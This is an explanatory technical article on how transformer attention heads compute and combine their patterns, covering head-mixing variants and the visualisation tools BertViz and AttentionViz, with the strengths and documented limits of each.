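# Visualising how attention heads exchange information: BertViz, AttentionViz and their limits

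## How attention heads work and where they can be mixed

In a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models such as ChatGPT and Claude, attention is the operation that moves information between positions in a text. A transformer has many layers, and each attention layer runs several attention heads in parallel. For each position in the text, a head produces a row of numbers that set how much information that position takes from every position. These rows form a square grid called the head's attention pattern. Visualisation tools such as BertViz draw one pattern per head. This makes sense in the standard design, where a head's pattern doesn't depend on the other heads in its layer, but in some variants of attention it does.

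*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer for machine translation and mentioned, as a side benefit, that attention might make models easier to interpret. Many of the model's heads seemed to follow the grammar or meaning of a sentence. A wave of visualisation work followed. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) recount the later dispute over whether attention is enough to explain what goes on inside a model.

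Attention patterns are hard to do without, because attention is the only part of a transformer that carries information from one position to another. But they don't explain why a head attends where it does. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, which Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku answers correctly with option B. It helps little to learn that the "B" in the answer came from the "B" in the question without also learning why certain heads attended to that option and not to the others. The researchers traced this to internal features that mark an answer as correct. Finding such an explanation requires first knowing where the heads attended, which the patterns show.

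### From tokens to an attention pattern

A language model cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector. The sizes are large: Serret (2026), in *Understanding Transformers and Attention Mechanisms*, gives a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens and vectors of 8,192 numbers for Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta. The model carries one such vector per token through all its layers, and each layer adds its result to it. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. Let $X$ be the matrix of these vectors at the input of one attention layer, with a row for each of the $n$ tokens. (Models also rescale the vectors before each layer, a step the formulas below leave out.)

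Head $i$ owns three learned matrices, and with them it computes a query, a key and a value for every token:

$$Q_i = XW_i^Q, \qquad K_i = XW_i^K, \qquad V_i = XW_i^V.$$

The query encodes what to search for, the key encodes what a search can match, and the value holds the content to pass on. The head then takes the dot product of every query with every key and divides by the square root of the key length $d_k$. The results are the attention logits:

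$$L_i = \frac{Q_iK_i^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}}.$$

The entry in row $s$ and column $t$ of $L_i$ measures how well the query of token $s$ matches the key of token $t$. The division is meant to help training. If the components of a query and a key are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance $d_k$, so without the division, vectors with more components would tend to give larger logits. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that large logits push the softmax, which is applied next, into a region where its gradients almost vanish and learning stalls.

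The softmax turns each row of logits into attention weights:

$$(A_i)_{st} = \frac{\exp\,(L_i)_{st}}{\sum_{u}\exp\,(L_i)_{su}}.$$

Every weight is non-negative and every row sums to 1, so each weight is relative to the others in its row. Adding the same constant to all the logits in a row leaves the weights unchanged, and a token can lose weight merely because another token in the row matches better. Models that generate text also apply a mask, which sets the logit to $-\infty$ wherever the key belongs to a later token than the query. This makes the weight zero, so heatmaps from these models have an empty upper triangle.

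The matrix $A_i$ is the attention pattern of head $i$. Multiplying it by the values $V_i$ gives the head's result, $A_iV_i$. The row of this result for token $s$ is an average of the value vectors, weighted by row $s$ of $A_i$.

### Why one picture per head is faithful

Several heads now have to become one output. Vaswani and colleagues used eight heads with queries, keys and values of 64 numbers each, laid the eight results side by side to get vectors of 512 numbers, and multiplied these by one large matrix, the output projection $W^O$. In general, for $H$ heads,

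$$Y = \mathrm{Concat}(A_1V_1, \ldots, A_HV_H)\,W^O.$$

Written like this, the layer looks as though it blends the heads thoroughly at the end. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, showed that the blending is only addition. Cut $W^O$ into $H$ blocks of rows, one for each head, and call them $W_1^O, \ldots, W_H^O$. Each head's result then meets only its own block, and the product becomes a sum:

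$$Y = \sum_{i=1}^{H} A_i V_i W_i^O.$$

The concatenated form survives in code because one big matrix product runs faster than many small ones. The two forms give the same numbers.

Everything with the index $i$ in this sum depends only on $X$ and head $i$'s own matrices. Deleting head 3, or filling its matrices with random numbers, would therefore not change the attention pattern of head 5 in the same layer as long as $X$ stayed the same. The heads' outputs are first combined in the addition, after all the layer's attention patterns have been computed.

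Elhage and colleagues imagine running a model built only from attention layers, recording all its attention patterns, and then running it again with those patterns held fixed. The second output is a linear function of the input tokens, because the recorded patterns replace the softmax, which was the only nonlinear step (setting the rescaling aside). So a set of $H$ pictures, one for each head, completely records the weights that a layer used on a given input, and each picture belongs to exactly one query matrix and one key matrix.

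An attention pattern records only weights. If a head puts a large weight on a value vector that is almost zero, it moves almost no information. When no token matches, a head will often put its weight on a default token with a small value vector. Elhage and colleagues therefore plotted patterns with each weight multiplied by the length of its value vector.

Attention heads that are computed separately can still share a function. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues describe preliminary work on an 18-layer transformer. They trained replacements for an attention layer, made of many small units that could each use their own weighted combination of the layer's attention patterns. When they restricted every unit to a single head, the replacement usually needed two to four times as many active units to reach the same accuracy. They took this as moderate evidence that ordinary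 models spread single functions over several heads. A reader who studies pictures of such heads one at a time may miss the shared function, even though each picture is correct.

### Three places where heads can mix

Head mixing is any step inside the attention layer that combines quantities from different heads before the output projection. In the computation above, it can be applied to the queries, keys and values, to the logits, or to the weights. Each case uses a mixing matrix whose entry $m_{ij}$ sets how much source head $j$ contributes to resulting head $i$. A prime marks a quantity after mixing. If the mixing matrix is the identity, the result is standard attention.

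| Kind of mixing | Where it acts | Algebra | Pattern of resulting head $i$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (standard attention) | nowhere | $A_i = \mathrm{softmax}(L_i)$ | Rows sum to 1; depends on head $i$'s matrices only |
| Projection mixing | queries, keys or values | $Q'_i = \sum_j m_{ij}Q_j$, and likewise for $K$ and $V$ | Rows sum to 1; mixed queries or keys change it, mixed values do not |
| Logit mixing | between logits and softmax | $A'_i = \mathrm{softmax}\big(\sum_j m_{ij}L_j\big)$ | Rows sum to 1; depends on the logits of all source heads |
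| Weight mixing | between softmax and values | $A'_i = \sum_j m_{ij}A_j$ | Rows sum to $\sum_j m_{ij}$; entries can be negative |

A model can mix its heads' attention logits, their attention weights, or both. *Talking-Heads Attention* (Shazeer, Lan and colleagues, 2020) introduces a method that mixes both, and also reports results for models trained with only one of the two.

Projection mixing creates comparisons that a standard layer never makes. If a variant mixes both queries and keys, with coefficients $m^Q_{ij}$ and $m^K_{ik}$, then

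$$Q'_iK_i'^\top = \sum_{j}\sum_{k} m^Q_{ij}\,m^K_{ik}\;Q_jK_k^\top,$$

and most of these terms pair the query of one head with the key of another. Mixing only the values is a gentler change. The patterns stay as they were, but the vectors that the weights multiply become blends.

If the mixing coefficients stay fixed after training and nothing nonlinear happens between the projection and the mixing, then $\sum_j m_{ij}Q_j = X\big(\sum_j m_{ij}W_j^Q\big)$, and the bracketed sum is simply another query matrix. Computing it once and storing it gives an ordinary multi-head layer whose heads are independent again. This kind of mixing may change how a model learns, but it poses no new problem for visualising the finished model, provided the picture shows the heads after mixing. A problem does arise when the coefficients depend on the input or when there is a nonlinear step between the projection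 and the mixing.

Logit mixing resists the same treatment. Its mixed logits are

$$L'_i = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_k}}\,X\Big(\sum_j m_{ij}\,W_j^Q W_j^{K\top}\Big)X^\top,$$

and the sum in the bracket can have a rank of up to $H d_k$, where a single head's matrix product has a rank of at most $d_k$. With the eight heads of 64 dimensions in the original transformer, that is 512 against 64. In general, then, no ordinary head of the same size could have produced the pattern. It is still a proper attention pattern, with non-negative rows that sum to 1, and a heatmap of it will look perfectly normal. What has gone is the link between the picture and one pair of query and key matrices.

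Because the softmax exponentiates the logits, adding logits across heads multiplies their attention weights. Up to a constant for each row, $(A'_i)_{st}$ equals $\prod_j (A_j)_{st}^{\,m_{ij}}$, where $A_j$ is the pattern source head $j$ would have had on its own. When the coefficients $m_{ij}$ are positive, a token needs substantial weight in all the contributing heads to get a large combined weight, and a near-zero weight in one head can make the combined weight small. A negative coefficient means that strong attention in the source head lowers the token's combined weight.

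Weight mixing takes a weighted sum of the source heads' attention weights, whereas logit mixing in effect multiplies them. With positive coefficients, a token that only one source head favours therefore keeps a share of the mixed weight. With negative coefficients, a mixed weight can fall below zero, so the layer subtracts a value vector, which a standard head's weights cannot do. The mixed weights in a row also need not sum to 1.

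Weight mixing also leaves two sets of pictures with a claim to the name. The softmax outputs $A_j$ still exist, one for each head, and each is still independent of the others. But the numbers that multiply the value vectors are those in $A'_i$. Regrouping the sum gives

$$Y = \sum_i A'_i V_i W_i^O = \sum_j A_j X \Big(\sum_i m_{ij} W_i^V W_i^O\Big),$$

so one may read the same layer as mixed patterns acting on ordinary values, or as ordinary patterns acting through larger combined matrices. Both readings are exact. A tool that records softmax outputs has opted for the second, whether or not its designers gave the matter any thought, and it would be a mistake to read its pictures as the weights on the values.

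### Composition across layers

Heads in ordinary transformers influence one another only across layers. The best-known example is the induction head, which continues a sequence that has occurred before. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) define it as a head that, on repeated random tokens, attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one and makes the model more likely to predict that token next.

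Induction takes two heads in different layers. Kamath and colleagues illustrate this with a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after a second "Aunt". In an earlier layer, a head that attends to the previous token copies information about "Aunt" into the vector at the position of "Sally". In a later layer, the induction head computes its keys from these updated vectors, so the key at "Sally" includes the information that "Aunt" came just before. The query at the second "Aunt" matches this key, so the head attends to "Sally" and copies the name forward.

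Elhage and colleagues call this K-composition because the earlier head's output enters through the keys. In Q- and V-composition, it enters through the queries and the values respectively. The later head's pattern depends on the earlier head, but only through $X$, the input to the later layer. We can therefore distinguish composition from mixing by holding $X$ fixed and changing the query matrix of another head in the same layer. In a standard transformer, the induction head's pattern stays the same. If the layer mixes queries, logits or weights across heads, the pattern will generally change.

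Induction does not require a second head in the layer. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) stresses that regular heads learn induction in standard training, and studies it in a model with two attention layers of one head each, so neither layer has multiple heads to mix. The order of learning also fits this account. In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) saw previous-token heads form first in a two-layer language model of about 3 million parameters, and induction heads form in the next stage of training.

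Composition makes pictures misleading in a different way from mixing. The weights in the picture are correct, but they don't show that a later head relies on the result. The pattern of a previous-token head, for example, is just a diagonal stripe. Elhage and colleagues warn that anyone who reads the pattern alone will misjudge what the head is for.

### Shared keys and values

Grouped-query attention is easier to mistake for head mixing, because groups of query heads in the same layer share keys and values. *GQA* (2023), the paper that proposed it, divides the query heads into groups and gives each group a single key head and a single value head. This saves memory, because a model generating text stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens, and fewer key and value heads mean less to store. According to *HydraHead* (2026), a paper on combining different kinds of attention in one model,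 grouped-query attention is now the predominant design in large language models.

If $g(i)$ is the group of head $i$, then in the notation of *Tensor Product Attention Is All You Need* (2025) the head uses its own $Q_i$ with the shared $K_{g(i)}$ and $V_{g(i)}$, so its pattern is

$$A_i = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{Q_iK_{g(i)}^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right).$$

Each query head has its own pattern, and no step adds up quantities from different heads. According to Serret, Llama 3 70B has 64 query heads and 8 key/value heads in each of its 80 layers. A tool that draws every pattern therefore needs 64 pictures per layer, or 5,120 for the whole model, and each picture is as faithful as in the original design. The eight query heads in a group share a key matrix, so changing that matrix alters all eight patterns, but changing one head's query matrix doesn't affect the other seven patterns.

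Something like mixing does occur once, if developers convert an existing standard model instead of training a new one. The method in *GQA* averages the original key heads in each group into one, and does the same for the value heads. This averaging changes the stored parameters before the converted model runs. The new model no longer contains the original key and value heads, so a picture of it doesn't need to show them.

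Multi-head latent attention, which DeepSeek uses in its V2 and V3 models, takes the sharing further by building the keys and values of all heads from one compressed vector per token. Each head still has its own queries and its own matrices for turning that vector into keys and values, so Serret can write a separate pattern for each of the 128 heads in a layer of DeepSeek-V2.

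## BertViz: one drawing for each head

In 2017 Llion Jones, a co-author of the original transformer paper, wrote a visualiser for multi-head attention and released it with Tensor2Tensor, a Google software library. He built it for translation models, which have an encoder that reads the source sentence and a decoder that writes the translation. By 2019 the models people most wanted to inspect had only one of these parts. Google's BERT is an encoder, in which every token can attend to every other, and OpenAI's GPT-2 is a decoder that generates text from left to right. Jesse Vig of the Palo Alto Research Center adapted Jones's tool to both models and added two views, work first presented in *Visualizing Attention in Transformer-Based Language Representation Models* (2019). The resulting Python package, BertViz, displays interactive drawings inside a notebook, a document that combines code with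 its output.

### Three views

*A Multiscale Visualization of Attention in the Transformer Model* (Vig, 2019) describes a head view, a model view and a neuron view. In the head view, the input text appears in two columns, and lines run from each attending token on the left to the tokens it attends to on the right. A line's colour identifies the head, and its opacity shows the attention weight. Vig uses the term "line weight", but in Jones's code every line is two pixels wide. The user picks a layer and switches its heads on or off by clicking a row of coloured squares. When several heads are on, their lines lie on top of one another. Pointing at a token hides every line but its own and shades the tokens at the other end. BERT can also take two sentences at once, and a menu can then restrict the lines to, for example, those that run from the first sentence to the second.

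The model view is a table of thumbnails, with a row for each layer and a column for each head. Clicking a thumbnail enlarges it. The thumbnails omit the tokens and show only the coarse shape of each attention pattern. In *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model*, Vig and Belinkov (2019) explain several shapes they saw in GPT-2. Horizontal stripes mean that tokens attend to their own position, and a triangle means that they attend to the first token. In deeper layers, some thumbnails have just a few sharp lines, which indicate that the head picks out specific relationships between tokens. The head view and the model view are both standard views, meaning displays that draw one attention pattern per head, as lines or as a heatmap.

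The neuron view goes back a step, to the vectors that produce the weights. "Neuron" here means a single component of a query or key vector. The user selects one token $s$, and five columns trace how one head computes its attention. The first column shows the query $q_s$ as a strip of coloured cells, and the second shows the key $k_t$ of every token $t$. The third multiplies query and key component by component. The fourth adds these products up to the dot product,

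$$q_s\cdot k_t=\sum_{c=1}^{d_k}q_{s,c}\,k_{t,c},$$

and the fifth gives the resulting attention weights. Blue cells are positive and orange cells negative, with stronger colour for larger values. The third column is the one that earns its space, because a reader can see there which few components make a dot product large.

### What Vig found, and how far one example goes

Vig demonstrated each view on a use case, starting with gender bias in GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads. Vig prompted the model with "The doctor asked the nurse a question", followed by either "She" or "He". After "She", the model wrote a reply that fits the nurse. After "He", it wrote that he asked her if she ever had a heart attack, which makes him the doctor. In the head view, Vig found a head that seemed to link pronouns to the people they refer to. In this head, "She" attended strongly to "nurse", and "He"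 attended more to "doctor". Vig concluded that the model may encode gender bias.

Comparing the two texts gives stronger evidence than a single picture would. GPT-2 masks later tokens, so the weights in the row for "She" depend only on the text up to and including that word, and the same is true for "He". Up to that point the texts differ only in the pronoun, with "doctor" and "nurse" in the same positions, so the pronoun must have shifted the attention. But the example covers only one pair of occupations and one head of 144, and Vig doesn't report how many other heads shift in the same way. It also doesn't show that this head caused the continuations to differ. Testing that would require changing the head's weights and checking whether the text changes, and Vig listed editing attention among the features still to be added.

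In the second use case, Vig gave BERT the sentences "the cat sat on the mat" and "the cat lay on the rug". Someone studying how a model recognises paraphrases would want to find the heads that connect the two sentences. In the model view these heads have a cross-hatched shape, and one of them, head 0 in layer 3 (BertViz counts from zero), is easy to spot. The model view is most useful for finding candidates like this. Vig didn't test whether BERT uses that head when it judges paraphrases, and the picture can't show whether it does.

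In the third use case, the neuron view helps trace an attention pattern to individual components of the query and key vectors, which a standard view cannot do. Head 10 in layer 1 of GPT-2 attends less to tokens the further back they are. Its query vectors are almost the same for every token except the first, so the pattern hardly depends on the content of the text. In a few components, the product of query and key falls steadily with distance, and these components seem to produce most of the decay in attention. Vig suggested editing them to lengthen or shorten the model's context, for instance to make it longer for a scientific text than for a children's story, but did not test this in the paper.

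Vig also shows the same head earlier in the paper, in the head view, for the text "The quick, brown fox jumps over the lazy", and describes its attention as spread roughly evenly over the previous words. Faint lines of slightly different opacity are hard to rank by eye, and the slope in the head's attention became visible only in the neuron view.

Even a clear pattern can suggest the wrong rule. Vig and Belinkov ran GPT-2 small on sentences from Wikipedia, 10,000 of them for the quantitative part, and measured how much of each head's attention connects words that stand in a grammatical dependency, such as a verb and its subject. With $A_{st}(x)$ for the weight from token $s$ to token $t$ in sentence $x$, and $\mathrm{dep}(s,t)$ equal to 1 if the two are in such a relation and 0 otherwise, their measure is

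$$\text{alignment}=\frac{\sum_x\sum_s\sum_{t\le s}A_{st}(x)\,\mathrm{dep}(s,t)}{\sum_x\sum_s\sum_{t\le s}A_{st}(x)}.$$

They left out attention to the first token, which was large and seemed uninformative. They also measured how much a head's pattern changes from sentence to sentence:

$$\text{variability}=\frac{\sum_x\sum_s\sum_{t\le s}\big|A_{st}(x)-\bar A_{st}\big|}{2\sum_x\sum_s\sum_{t\le s}A_{st}(x)},$$

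where $\bar A_{st}$ is the mean over all sentences. A value near 0 means that the head goes by position and ignores content.

Head 11 in layer 4 had the highest alignment of any head, 0.42, but it simply attends to the previous token, whatever that token is. Its variability was the lowest, 0.004. In this corpus, a token has a 42% chance of being in a dependency with its neighbour, so looking back one place is enough to produce the alignment score. On a well-chosen sentence, the head would look as if it had learned grammar, and no single drawing could have distinguished the two explanations, because the lines would be the same either way.

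The corpus also makes it possible to measure how strongly a head favours a type of word. Head 0 in layer 9 gives 43% of its attention to nouns, compared with an average of 21% across all heads. A single sentence in which a head attends to nouns would be consistent with either figure.

Researchers at Anthropic drew a similar lesson for HeadVis, a 2026 tool for studying individual attention heads. They write on the Transformer Circuits Thread, the company's interpretability research site, that a head can appear to behave quite differently on a broad range of text than on a specific dataset. HeadVis therefore combines attention patterns with statistics on their distribution. A BertViz drawing is accurate evidence about one input. It can refute a claim that a head never does something and prompt a hypothesis about what the head usually does. Researchers also dispute whether attention weights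 explain a model's prediction, and the BertViz documentation includes a warning that they may not.

### Many heads on one screen

Superimposing works for two or three heads. Jones's code sets each line's opacity to its attention weight divided by the number of heads switched on. This keeps the drawing from turning solid, but it also makes each head fainter as more are switched on. Lines from different heads between the same two tokens have the same endpoints, and the code draws the heads in order, so a later head covers an earlier one.

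Suppose two heads both give the same token a weight of 0.8. BertViz draws each line at an opacity of 0.4. The line on top contributes 0.4 of the visible colour and the one beneath it contributes $0.4\times(1-0.4)=0.24$, so the colour on the screen leans toward the higher-numbered head even though the weights are equal. The palette has only ten colours, which was enough for the eight heads of the original transformer, but the colours repeat from the eleventh head on.

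When the reader points at a token, the code gives each selected head its own narrow strip beside every target token and sets the strip's opacity to the head's undivided attention weight. This makes it easier to compare heads side by side, one token at a time.

In either form, a shared target shows only that two heads attended to the same token. The drawing would be the same whether or not one head influenced the other. This loses no information in a standard layer, where the heads' patterns don't depend on one another. But BertViz has no way to show a mixing matrix, which consists entirely of relations between heads. Position on the screen already represents tokens, colour the head and opacity the weight. In the model view, a thumbnail's place in the table represents its layer and head, and the neuron view follows one head at a time. None of the three views has a mark that connects one head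 to another.

The model view avoids overlap by giving every head its own cell, but this takes a lot of space. Vig counted $24\times16=384$ patterns for BERT-Large, the bigger of the two original BERT models. Even for the smaller BERT, which has 144 heads, the picture in Vig's paper shows only 4 layers of 6 heads. At 50 pixels a side, thumbnails for the 5,120 heads of Llama 3 70B would fill an area 3,200 pixels wide and 4,000 high, nearly twice the height of a 4K screen.

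Many open models are smaller than that. Lin and Chanin (2026) announced in *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs* that Neuronpedia, a public site for exploring the insides of models, had HeadVis pages for more than 36,000 heads from 37 models, with Qwen 3.5 0.8B as the featured model. That is an average of about 970 heads per model, two and a half times as many as BERT-Large has. BertViz lets the user restrict the model view to chosen layers and heads. This makes the table manageable, but a user who already knows which heads to choose has less need of an overview.

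### The input: whatever the model returns

To use BertViz's head view or model view, the user runs a model, collects its attention weights and passes them to BertViz with the tokens; BertViz only draws them. The weights must be in the format used by Hugging Face, a company whose software library provides code for many open models. This format is a list with one array per layer. Each array has four dimensions: the number of texts processed together (which must be 1 for BertViz), the number of heads, the number of query tokens and the number of key tokens. Encoder-decoder models have three such lists, one for attention within the encoder's text, one for attention within the decoder's text and one for attention from the decoder's text to the encoder's.

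Small differences in how someone runs the model can produce attention output in the wrong format. In the Hugging Face forum post *What is the dimensionality of output_attentions?*, a user expected a list of arrays from GPT-2 but got a list of lists. The user's code had asked the model to generate text, which runs the model again for every new token and returns a separate set of layer outputs each time.

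BertViz works with any standard transformer whose attention weights are in this form, including models from outside Hugging Face. The `output_attentions` setting requests the weights, but the model's programmer decides which array is returned. In a model with weight mixing, that could be the softmax outputs or the mixed weights, and BertViz would draw either one under the same title.

Often the model returns no attention array. In another forum post, *Help me understand output_attentions & Whisper's attention mechanism options*, a user of the speech recognition model Whisper wanted faster attention but also needed a timestamp for each word, which seemed to require the attention weights. Whisper's code offered three implementations of attention. The slowest, called "eager", returned the weights, but the two faster ones did not support this. The user was puzzled because they had assumed that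 the setting only collects numbers the model computes anyway.

The eager implementation computes the whole grid of logits, stores it, applies the softmax, stores the result and multiplies it by the values. For 64 heads and a text of 10,000 tokens, one layer's grid has 6.4 billion entries, or 12.8 gigabytes at two bytes each. Faster implementations, of which FlashAttention is the best known, use fused kernels. These are programs for a graphics processor that carry out all these steps in one go and never write the grid to main memory.

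Such a kernel can skip the grid because a softmax average doesn't need all its terms at once. For a given query, the kernel goes through the keys in blocks and keeps three running quantities: the largest logit so far, $m$; a sum of exponentials, $\ell$; and a weighted sum of value vectors, $o$. When a block $B$ with logits $x_t$ and values $v_t$ comes in, the kernel finds the new maximum $m'$ and updates the other two:

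$$\ell'=e^{m-m'}\ell+\sum_{t\in B}e^{x_t-m'},\qquad o'=e^{m-m'}o+\sum_{t\in B}e^{x_t-m'}v_t.$$

After the last block, $o/\ell$ is exactly the head's result for that query. The attention weight of key $t$ would be $e^{x_t-m}/\ell$, with the final $m$ and $\ell$, but by the time the kernel has those values, it has discarded the logits of the earlier blocks and has no full row of weights to return. Getting the weights requires computing the logits again and storing the full grid, which in practice means loading the model with the eager implementation. The eager implementation gives the same output up to rounding, so the pictures remain valid for a model that normally runs with a fused kernel.

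### Negative weights and rows that don't sum to 1

A standard softmax produces weights between 0 and 1, and the drawing code relies on this without checking it. BertViz's Python code checks that each array has four dimensions and that the number of positions matches the number of tokens, then passes the weights to the browser unchanged. Jones's script, which Vig's head view closely follows, divides the weights by the number of selected heads and uses the results as opacities. It doesn't treat negative numbers separately or rescale rows.

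Browsers treat any opacity below 0 as 0 and any above 1 as 1. A weight of −0.4 therefore gives an invisible line, just as a weight of 0 does. With one head selected, weights of 1.3 and 1 look the same, but with two heads selected, their opacities are halved to 0.65 and 0.5, so the lines look different.

A row that sums to 0.5 looks faint, much like an ordinary row that spreads its attention over many tokens, and a row that sums to 2 looks bold. BertViz gives no warning in any of these cases, so it would load and display the output of a layer with weight mixing like any other. The neuron view does have a colour for negative numbers, but uses it for queries, keys and their products, where negative values are normal.

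### Documented limits and upkeep

The documentation describes BertViz as a tool for shorter inputs. Long texts and large models slow it down, and a long text can disconnect the session on Colab, Google's hosted notebook service. This is because Jones's script creates a line for every pair of tokens in every head of the layer. It also creates lines for heads that are switched off, but makes them fully transparent. For 100 tokens and a layer with 64 heads, the script creates 640,000 lines.

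The Python code also writes the attention weights of all the included layers into the page as text. That means about 154,000 numbers for BERT-Large with a 20-token sentence, and 5.12 billion for Llama 3 70B with 1,000 tokens. The documented remedy is to include fewer layers, which reduces the data proportionally. Shortening the text helps more, because the number of weights grows with the square of its length.

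The neuron view works only with the modified versions of BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa (a variant of BERT) that come with the package. It needs query and key vectors, which Hugging Face's interface doesn't return, so Vig changed the models' code to provide them.

BertViz is still available and popular, but its code rarely changes. In spring 2025, Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects, listed 22 open issues and dated the last code change to August 2023. RepoPi's *jessevig bertviz*, a page of statistics on the project, dates the latest commit to 8 January 2026 and records 159 new stars (GitHub bookmarks) in 96 days. Beam's *jessevig/bertviz*, another tracker, counts about 8,200 stars and six contributors, and rates the project as stale.

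BertViz 1.4.1 was still the newest release in October 2026. The head view and the model view can work with new models if someone can extract the attention weights in the right format, but the neuron view needs new code for each model. In March 2024 a user asked for a neuron view that supports the Llama models, but the documentation still lists only the original three models.

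## AttentionViz: plotting queries and keys together

A BertViz drawing covers one text, so anyone who wants to know what a head usually does has to compare many drawings. *AttentionViz* (Yeh, Chen and colleagues, 2023) combines many inputs in a single picture by plotting the query and key vectors from which attention weights are computed. Each point is the query or key of one token, and queries should lie close to the keys they attend to. The paper applies this method to BERT, GPT-2 and ViT, a vision transformer that cuts an image into square patches and treats each patch as a token.

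### From vectors to points

To plot one head, the tool runs a sample of inputs through the model and collects every query and key the head computes. For language models, the sample is 200 random sentences, which give about 10,000 vectors of 64 numbers each, half of them queries and half keys. For vision models, the sample is 10 images for ViT-32, which uses patches of 32 by 32 pixels, and 4 images for ViT-16, whose smaller patches yield more tokens per image.

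AttentionViz adjusts the query and key vectors in two ways, then projects them into two or three dimensions using the user's choice of PCA, t-SNE or UMAP. PCA keeps the directions along which the vectors vary most and drops the rest. t-SNE and UMAP are designed to keep near neighbours together, but they distort longer distances. Queries appear in green and keys in pink unless the user picks another colouring.

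The reason to expect closeness to mean attention is a piece of school geometry:

$$\|q_s-k_t\|^2=\|q_s\|^2+\|k_t\|^2-2\,q_s\cdot k_t.$$

If every query had the same length and every key had the same length, the first two terms would be constant and the closest key would always have the largest dot product. In real heads, the vectors vary in length, and the queries and keys often form separate clouds. The two adjustments reduce these problems without changing any attention weights.

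### Two adjustments that leave attention unchanged

The first adjustment moves the keys. Add the same vector $v$ to every key, and the dot product of query $s$ with key $t$ becomes

$$q_s\cdot(k_t+v)=q_s\cdot k_t+q_s\cdot v.$$

The extra term depends on the query but not on the key, so it adds the same amount to every logit in row $s$. The softmax output doesn't change, because the exponential of that amount is a common factor in the numerator and denominator and cancels.

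Adding any vector $v$ to every key leaves the attention weights unchanged, so Yeh and colleagues choose the $v$ that moves the centre of the keys onto the centre of the queries. Adding a vector $b$ to every query would change the weights, because it adds $b\cdot k_t$ to the logits, which differs from key to key.

The second adjustment multiplies every query by a number $c$ and divides every key by it. Since $(c\,q_s)\cdot(k_t/c)=q_s\cdot k_t$, the logits do not change. The researchers choose the $c$ for which distance correlates most strongly with dot product over the query-key pairs, giving close pairs more weight because readers look at those pairs.

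There is a catch, which the paper mentions in passing. The tool measures cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors, and stretching a vector doesn't change its angle. The scaling matters only in combination with the shift. Suppose the scaling comes first and the shift then aligns the centres. With $\bar q$ and $\bar k$ for the average query and key, the new key is $(k_t-\bar k)/c+c\,\bar q$, and its angle to the query is the angle between

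$$q_s\quad\text{and}\quad k_t-\bar k+c^2\,\bar q.$$

So $c$ sets how strongly the average query pulls all the keys in its own direction.

### How closely distance tracks attention

To check whether closer query-key pairs have larger dot products, the team computed Spearman's rank correlation between cosine distance and dot product for each head. A value of −1 would mean that closeness and dot product rank the pairs in the same order. On Wikipedia sentences, the mean over heads was −0.938 for BERT and −0.792 for GPT-2. On photographs, it was −0.873 for ViT-32 and −0.884 for ViT-16. Euclidean distance generally correlated less strongly with dot product.

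These correlations are strong, but the GPT-2 figure still leaves much room for error. As a rough estimate, if distances and dot products followed a joint normal distribution, the closer of two random query-key pairs from a BERT head with the average correlation would have the smaller dot product about one time in nine. For GPT-2, it would be about one time in five. Some GPT-2 heads must have weaker correlations still, since −0.792 is an average. Readers can take a cluster in a GPT-2 plot as a hint about what the head matches, but they would need to check any particular pair against its actual attention weight.

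Ordering keys by cosine distance from a query can give a different result from ordering them by dot product, partly because cosine distance ignores length. For a query of length 1, a key of length 4 pointing in the same direction has a cosine distance of 0 and a dot product of 4. A key of length 10 at an angle of 60 degrees to the query has a distance of 0.5 and a dot product of 5, so it gets more attention despite being further away.

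The correlations also describe the 64-dimensional vectors. The flattening to two dimensions comes afterwards and adds errors of its own.

Even with a perfect correlation, closeness in the plot would still be misleading in two cases. Most points near a given query come from other sentences, which its token can't attend to. Their closeness indicates what the head would favour if the tokens appeared in the same sentence. In GPT-2, a query may also sit beside a key from later in its own sentence, where the mask sets the attention weight to zero.

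### 144 heads at once

The tool opens on the matrix view, a grid of small scatterplots with a row for each layer and a column for each head. All the models in the study have 12 layers of 12 heads, so the grid holds 144 plots. It resembles BertViz's model view, except that each cell summarises many inputs. Searching for a word highlights it in all 144 plots. The user can colour the points by the token's position in the sentence, by vector length or, for images, by the patch's row or column.

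Clicking a plot opens the single view, which enlarges one head and can label the points. Clicking a point there highlights all the tokens from the same input, and the user can overlay lines from each token to the two it attends to most. (The team drew only two to keep the plot legible.)

The same click opens the sentence view, a line drawing modelled on BertViz, or, for ViT, the image view. The image view lays a heatmap over the picture to show where one patch attends, or draws an arrow for each patch's strongest connection. It can also show every connection with a weight above 0.1. These side-panel views are important because they display real attention weights, so a user can use them to check what the scatterplot seems to show.

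### What the plots revealed

Several BERT heads in layer 3 form spirals. When Yeh and colleagues coloured head 9 in that layer by position, the tokens ran in order from the outside of the spiral to the inside, and the sentence view confirmed that each token attends to the next. Other positional heads form small clumps. Colouring tokens by their position modulo 5 makes small offsets, such as one position, easier to see. The shape seems to depend on whether a head attends at one offset or several.

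Where queries and keys overlap almost completely, tokens tend to attend to themselves and to other copies of the same word, and words with related meanings lie close together. Users can quickly check whether a head attends by meaning by typing a word into the search box. The matches form one or a few clusters if it does, and scatter if the head is positional.

The shapes stayed much the same across language datasets, except on a test of whether one sentence follows from another. On that test, some later BERT heads arrange the points in layered bands, with the start of the text on top and the end, in reverse order, underneath. These heads attend most to the start, middle and end of the text, which could help the model tell the two sentences apart.

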